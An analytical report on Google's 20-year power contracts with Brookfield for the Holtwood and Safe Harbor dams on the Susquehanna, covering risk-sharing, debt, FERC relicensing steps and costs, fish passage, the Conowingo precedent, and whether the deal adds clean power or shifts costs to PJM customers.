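Brookfield probably carries most of the risk of low water. Dry periods are a normal part of its business, and in the third quarter of 2025 its entire hydropower fleet produced 18 percent less than its long-term average. If Google pays only for what the dams produce, a shortfall of that size over a full year would cost Brookfield about $26 million in revenue. Brookfield could lose more if it promised to deliver a fixed amount. Google would bear that loss only if it pays a fixed fee, but even if it pays by the MWh, Google has to find other electricity when the river is low, perhaps at a high price.

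Google takes the risk that market prices fall below what it has agreed to pay. Wholesale prices also differ from place to place within PJM, so power could be cheap at the dams and expensive at a data centre in another state. The companies have not said who pays the difference.

Brookfield and its lenders bear the risk that Google fails to pay. That risk looks small, and if Google defaulted, Brookfield could still sell the two dams' power to someone else. It is not public whether Google's parent company, Alphabet, guarantees the payments.

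Brookfield has called the 2026 debt long-term but has not said when it falls due. If the company repays it steadily out of Google's payments, little will be left when the contracts end. If a large balance remains, Brookfield will have to borrow again at the interest rates of the time, against dams that may no longer have a buyer for their power. At the end of September 2025, Brookfield Renewable had $31.9 billion of debt secured only on the assets it financed, and $4.1 billion of corporate borrowing. If the Safe Harbor debt is also secured only on the plants, as seems likely, lenders could claim them but not the rest of the company, so the lenders would share in a bad outcome.

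Both dams also need new federal licences during the contracts. Utility Dive's *A new nuclear partnership* noted that a committed buyer can make relicensing easier. As the owner, Brookfield has to obtain the licences and would normally pay for any work they require. The companies have not disclosed whether Google's price would change if a new licence raised costs or left less water for the turbines, or whether either side could end a contract if FERC refused a licence.

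## Relicensing the dams, and whether the deal adds clean power

The federal licences for Holtwood and Safe Harbor expire in 2030, so Brookfield needs new ones early in Google's 20-year contracts. Brookfield began relicensing before the companies announced their deal in July 2025. That timing weakens the claim that Google is keeping the dams' clean power on the grid, although a long contract makes an expensive new licence easier to afford.

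### Two licences from 1980

FERC licensed both dams in 1980. Holtwood's licence originally ran until September 2014, according to the Low Impact Hydropower Institute's *Reviewer’s Report* (2020). PPL, the utility that then owned the dam, wanted to build a second powerhouse and asked for 16 more years. FERC agreed in October 2009 in its *Order Amending License and Revising Annual Charges* (2009), and the licence now expires on 31 August 2030. The Hydropower Reform Coalition reported that PPL wanted the new term to end at about the same time as Safe Harbor's licence.

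Safe Harbor's licence expires in April 2030. The coalition gives the date as 18 April, but its dates for Holtwood differ from FERC's by a few days, so the exact day is uncertain.

### How FERC renews a licence

At least five years before its licence expires, an owner must file a notice of intent and a document describing the plant and its known effects on the river. FERC then begins "scoping", in which it asks agencies, tribes and the public which environmental questions it should examine. They can also request studies. FERC decides which studies the owner must do, and these usually take one or two years. The owner's application is due at least two years before the old licence expires.

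FERC's staff then review the environmental effects. Federal fisheries agencies can require fish lifts or ladders, which FERC has to include in the licence. Under Section 401 of the Clean Water Act, the state must also certify that the plant will meet state water-quality standards. The state has up to a year to act and can add its own conditions. If it refuses, FERC cannot issue the licence.

FERC's commissioners make the final decision, and a new licence usually lasts 30 to 50 years. If the old licence expires before they decide, FERC issues annual licences that let the plant keep running on its existing terms.

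| Step | Safe Harbor | Holtwood |
|---|---|---|
| FERC publishes its opening notice | 6 June 2025 | 6 June 2025 |
| Public comments and study requests due | 31 July 2025 | 31 July 2025 |
| FERC decides on studies (expected) | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| First study results due (expected) | February 2027 | February 2027 |
| Application due | April 2028 | 31 August 2028 |
| Current licence expires | April 2030 | 31 August 2030 |

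The expected dates follow FERC's standard timetable, and the actual dates may differ. On that timetable, Brookfield would be finishing its first year of studies in December 2026. Safe Harbor's docket number is P-1025-091, and FERC's *Environmental Site Review of the Safe Harbor Hydroelectric Project* (2025) announced two scoping meetings in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, on 25 June 2025. FERC opened Holtwood's docket, P-1881-122, with *BIF III Holtwood, LLC; Notice of Intent To File License Application* (2025). BIF III Holtwood is the Brookfield subsidiary that owns the dam.

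FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said in January 2026 that she wanted to relicense existing plants "as quickly as possible" (FERC, 2026). A month later the commission shortened its environmental reviews for hydropower decisions with little or no environmental impact (FERC, 2026). Relicensing two large dams on a contested river is unlikely to qualify for the shorter reviews. FERC also plans to consider cumulative effects at Safe Harbor, according to PolicyRisk's *Hydro Project Renewal Kicks Off with Public Input Call* (2025), so its review can include the other dams on the river.

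### What people want from the river

Fish passage will probably be the hardest issue. American shad live in the ocean and swim up rivers to spawn. In 2001, hundreds of thousands of shad and river herring passed Conowingo, the dam nearest the Chesapeake Bay. By 2016, the yearly numbers had fallen to about 1,500 shad and 1,000 herring, according to a news digest by Saving Seafood. That year, Conowingo's owner agreed to move up to 100,000 of each past the lower river's four dams.

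Fisheries agencies want each dam to pass 75 percent of the adult shad that got past the dam below it, or 85 percent of those that reach the foot of the dam. The Susquehanna Anadromous Fish Restoration Cooperative (2021), through which the agencies work together, explained these targets in a letter about York Haven, the dam above Safe Harbor. Even if Holtwood, Safe Harbor and York Haven all met the 75 percent target, fewer than half of the shad that passed Conowingo would get past all three:

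100 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 42

The agencies also want 85 percent of adult eels to survive each dam on their way to the sea. At that rate, about 52 percent of the eels from above York Haven would survive all four dams.

The cooperative listed Holtwood, but not Safe Harbor, among the plants with these targets in their licences. The agencies will probably ask FERC to add them to Safe Harbor's. In its shad habitat plan, the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC, 2025) sets the same passage goals for all four dams. It recommends writing the goals into FERC licences and adding fish-passage capacity where a dam falls short.

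Holtwood already has a fish lift, and PPL proposed changes to improve upstream passage as part of its expansion, according to FERC's *Amending the license to increase the installed capacity* (2008). In 2022 Brookfield was still working with the agencies to reach 85 percent. Russo reported that the US Fish and Wildlife Service had raised concerns about fish passage and oxygen levels, but that both it and FERC believed Brookfield was complying with its licence. Relicensing would let both agencies ask for more than the current licence requires.

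When no water is going over the Holtwood dam, pools in the old riverbed below it can become isolated, and algae can lower their oxygen. Holtwood had no minimum flow requirement until the 2009 changes, which required a flow of 200 cubic feet per second through one channel to protect its water quality.

Dam owners tend to stress the trade-offs in such rules. The *Conowingo Flow and Habitat Memo* (2023), part of the owner's case in Maryland, argued that a flow helping one species can harm another, and that regulators should also weigh the effect on power production and its economics.

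Boaters also make requests. At Bear Swamp, a pumped-storage plant in Massachusetts, FERC required the owner to keep its reservoir level within a five-foot range for two hours on certain days to support whitewater boating. After the owner objected, FERC allowed the plant to depart from that range when the grid operator needs it to, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Modifies Bear Swamp Hydropower License Condition Governing Whitewater Releases* (2026). A similar exception at Holtwood or Safe Harbor would protect power supplies in an emergency, but not Brookfield's ordinary profits from generating at peak hours.

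A separate project could complicate the use of Safe Harbor's reservoir, Lake Clarke. FERC has given York Energy Storage a preliminary permit to study a pumped-storage plant nearby, and opponents have challenged the permit in a federal appeals court, according to FERC (2026). The permit does not allow construction, but it gives the company priority to apply for a licence.

### What happened at Conowingo

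Renewing a dam's licence on this river can take years. FERC published notice of the renewal application for Conowingo, 15 miles downstream of Holtwood, in May 2013. The old licence expired on 31 August 2014, and FERC issued the new 50-year licence in March 2021, nearly eight years after the notice. The owners of Holtwood and Safe Harbor joined that case (FERC, 2021).

Much of the delay came from a dispute with Maryland over water quality. Conowingo's reservoir once trapped sediment, but it is now essentially full, and storms can wash large amounts of sediment into the bay. Maryland certified the dam in 2018 with conditions that the owner, then Exelon, fought in court. In a 2019 settlement, the state agreed to waive its certification if FERC put the settlement's terms in the licence, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment.

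River groups challenged the arrangement, and in 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the licence. The court ruled that Maryland could not waive a certification it had already granted, so FERC had no authority to issue the licence, according to the Chesapeake Bay Foundation's *Court of Appeals Vacates Maryland’s Conowingo Dam License*.

Constellation, which had taken over the dam, reached a new settlement worth $340 million in October 2025 after more than a year of mediation. *Governor Moore Announces Historic Conowingo Dam Agreement*, from the Maryland Governor's Office, valued the improvements in the earlier settlement at $230 million. The river groups supported the new settlement this time. Ted Evgeniadis, the Lower Susquehanna Riverkeeper, said it "improves water quality and protects aquatic species for the next 50 years", Water Power Magazine reported.

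Several counties on Maryland's Eastern Shore appealed because the state had not consulted them, but all had withdrawn by early January 2026. The settlement includes $18.7 million over 25 years for dredging, or for other environmental work if an army study advises against dredging, according to *Conowingo Dam appeal dropped, allowing $340M settlement to go forward* (Condon, 2026).

Constellation still needed a new licence from FERC. The company did not mention one among the regulatory developments in its report for the second quarter of 2026, so it was probably still waiting that summer, almost twelve years after the original licence expired. The dam has kept generating power throughout.

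Brookfield may have an easier time, because its dams are farther from the bay and Pennsylvania certifies them. But Holtwood is only about seven miles from the state line, and Maryland can object if it believes the dam's discharge will harm its water.

### What new conditions could cost

The Conowingo settlement gives a rough idea of the possible expense. That dam has a capacity of about 570 MW. At the same cost per megawatt, Holtwood and Safe Harbor would together have to pay about $400 million:

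$340 million × 670 ÷ 570 ≈ $400 million

Spread evenly over a 50-year licence, that would be $8 million a year, or about $4 per MWh. Exelon's *FERC Renews Conowingo Dam’s Operating License* put the improvements under the 2021 licence at up to $700 million. The same method would then give a higher estimate for Brookfield's dams of $16 million a year, or about $9 per MWh. These averages spread the cost evenly, but an owner has to pay for a new fish lift near the start of the licence. Conowingo's costs may also be unusually high because of its sediment problem.

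Brookfield would also lose electricity if it had to send more water around the turbines. Holtwood makes about 4.1 kilowatts from each cfs at full output, so diverting another 1,000 cfs all year would cost up to:

1,000 × 4.1 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 36,000 MWh

At $80 per MWh, that is $2.9 million a year. The actual loss would be smaller, because on high-flow days the river brings more water than the turbines can use. A rule that made Brookfield run more water through the turbines at night might not reduce total generation, but it would leave less energy to sell during peak hours, when power is worth more.

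A late licence would be less of a problem for Google than one with expensive conditions. The dams could keep supplying power under annual licences, and Brookfield could save money because it would not yet have to meet the new conditions. But the delay would leave lenders and investors unsure of the dams' future costs.

Brookfield could also reject a new licence and give up the plant if it found the terms too expensive. The companies have not said whether the contracts would prevent this. A promise to keep the dams running whatever the licence cost would go beyond what the law requires, but nobody has announced one.

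### Would the dams have closed without Google?

A contract with an old dam's owner could count as adding clean power if it kept the plant from closing or paid for work that increased its output.

Owners sometimes give up hydropower plants. Pacific Gas and Electric has applied to surrender its licence for the Potter Valley project in California and decommission it, according to FERC's *Scoping Document 1 for the proposed Potter Valley Hydroelectric Project* (2026). In Wyoming, the Shoshone Irrigation District missed the deadline to say whether it would renew the licence for its Garland Canal plant, PolicyRisk reported. Both projects are much smaller than Brookfield's two dams.

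An owner with a long contract is less likely to surrender its licence, because it knows roughly what it will earn while it pays for studies, repairs and fish passage. Google's contracts would cover at least the first 15 years or so of the new licences, when owners would do much of that spending. A buyer's commitment could well keep a barely profitable dam operating.

Holtwood and Safe Harbor do not look like such dams. FERC's rules required Brookfield to declare its plans for Safe Harbor in a notice of intent by April 2025, three months before the Google announcement. The notice does not oblige an owner to finish relicensing, and Brookfield may already have been negotiating with Google. But it had also been maintaining the plant. Russo reported in 2022 that one of Holtwood's old turbine units had been taken apart and rebuilt since 2014.

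Brookfield also had a good alternative to Google's contracts, which was to sell the dams' output on the open market. At PJM's average energy price in 2025 and the capacity price from that July's auction, the dams could earn about $120 million a year. Even at 2024's much lower energy and capacity prices, they would earn about $66 million. Brookfield has not published their operating costs, but the dams need no fuel, and the Conowingo comparison suggests relicensing costs of $8 million to $16 million a year. Brookfield would very probably have renewed the licences without Google. If it had not, another company could have applied for them.

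The last major upgrade at the two dams was Holtwood's second powerhouse. In 2009, almost sixteen years before the Google deal, FERC granted PPL a longer licence in return for that investment. Neither Google nor Brookfield has announced an increase in capacity at either dam as part of the deal.

Later contracts could add more clean power, since the framework also covers upgraded plants. PolicyRisk's *West Virginia Hydro Plant Plans Turbine Swap and Grid Switch* (2026) describes a plan to replace the turbines at Hawks Nest in West Virginia and produce more power for the regional grid. If a contract made such a project possible, the extra output could be credited to it. Brookfield may also build new wind or solar farms with the money it borrowed against the Google contracts, but it has not promised Google that it will.

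Some nuclear contracts have a stronger claim to adding clean power. Microsoft's 20-year contract supports the restart of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. Constellation (2025) reported that Meta agreed to buy the full output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois for 20 years. Clinton was already running, but it has relied on a state support programme that ends in May 2027. The deal also includes a 30 MW increase in the plant's output.

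If Google's new data centres use as much electricity as Holtwood and Safe Harbor produce, about 1.87 million MWh a year, other plants will have to generate that much more to meet the new demand, because the dams were already supplying the grid. If efficient gas plants generate it, at about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, they will emit roughly 750,000 tonnes a year. Google can still count the dams' electricity as clean under current accounting rules.

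The contracts would offset some of those emissions if they made the dams less likely to close. If the dams had a 5 percent chance of closing without Google, the contracts would preserve an average of about 93,000 MWh a year, or a twentieth of the new demand.

### Who pays for the new demand?

Other electricity customers in PJM are already paying for the growth of data centres. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributed about $23 billion, roughly half, of the cost of three capacity auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025 to existing and expected data-centre demand. It has argued that new data centres should bring their own new generation.

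Power companies reply that waiting for new plants would hold back the economy. Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, said in August 2026 that "we're never going to build this economy" if every data centre has to wait for new plants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. Constellation profits from selling power from existing plants, but new ones do take years to build and connect.

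Contracts such as Google's also leave the plants on the grid. Holtwood and Safe Harbor still supply PJM, and Google's data centres must still pay to use its power lines. Amazon's plan to take more power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, also in Pennsylvania, was more contentious. Two utility companies argued that it could shift up to $140 million a year in grid costs to other customers, and FERC rejected the proposal in November 2024.

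Google's contracts with Brookfield therefore probably do little to raise other customers' bills by themselves. The data centres raise prices by using more electricity, whether or not Google has a contract with a dam. However, the contracts prevent local utilities from buying the same power at a fixed price for 20 years, and they don't ease the shortage. PJM's planned backstop auction would help other customers more because it would add supply.
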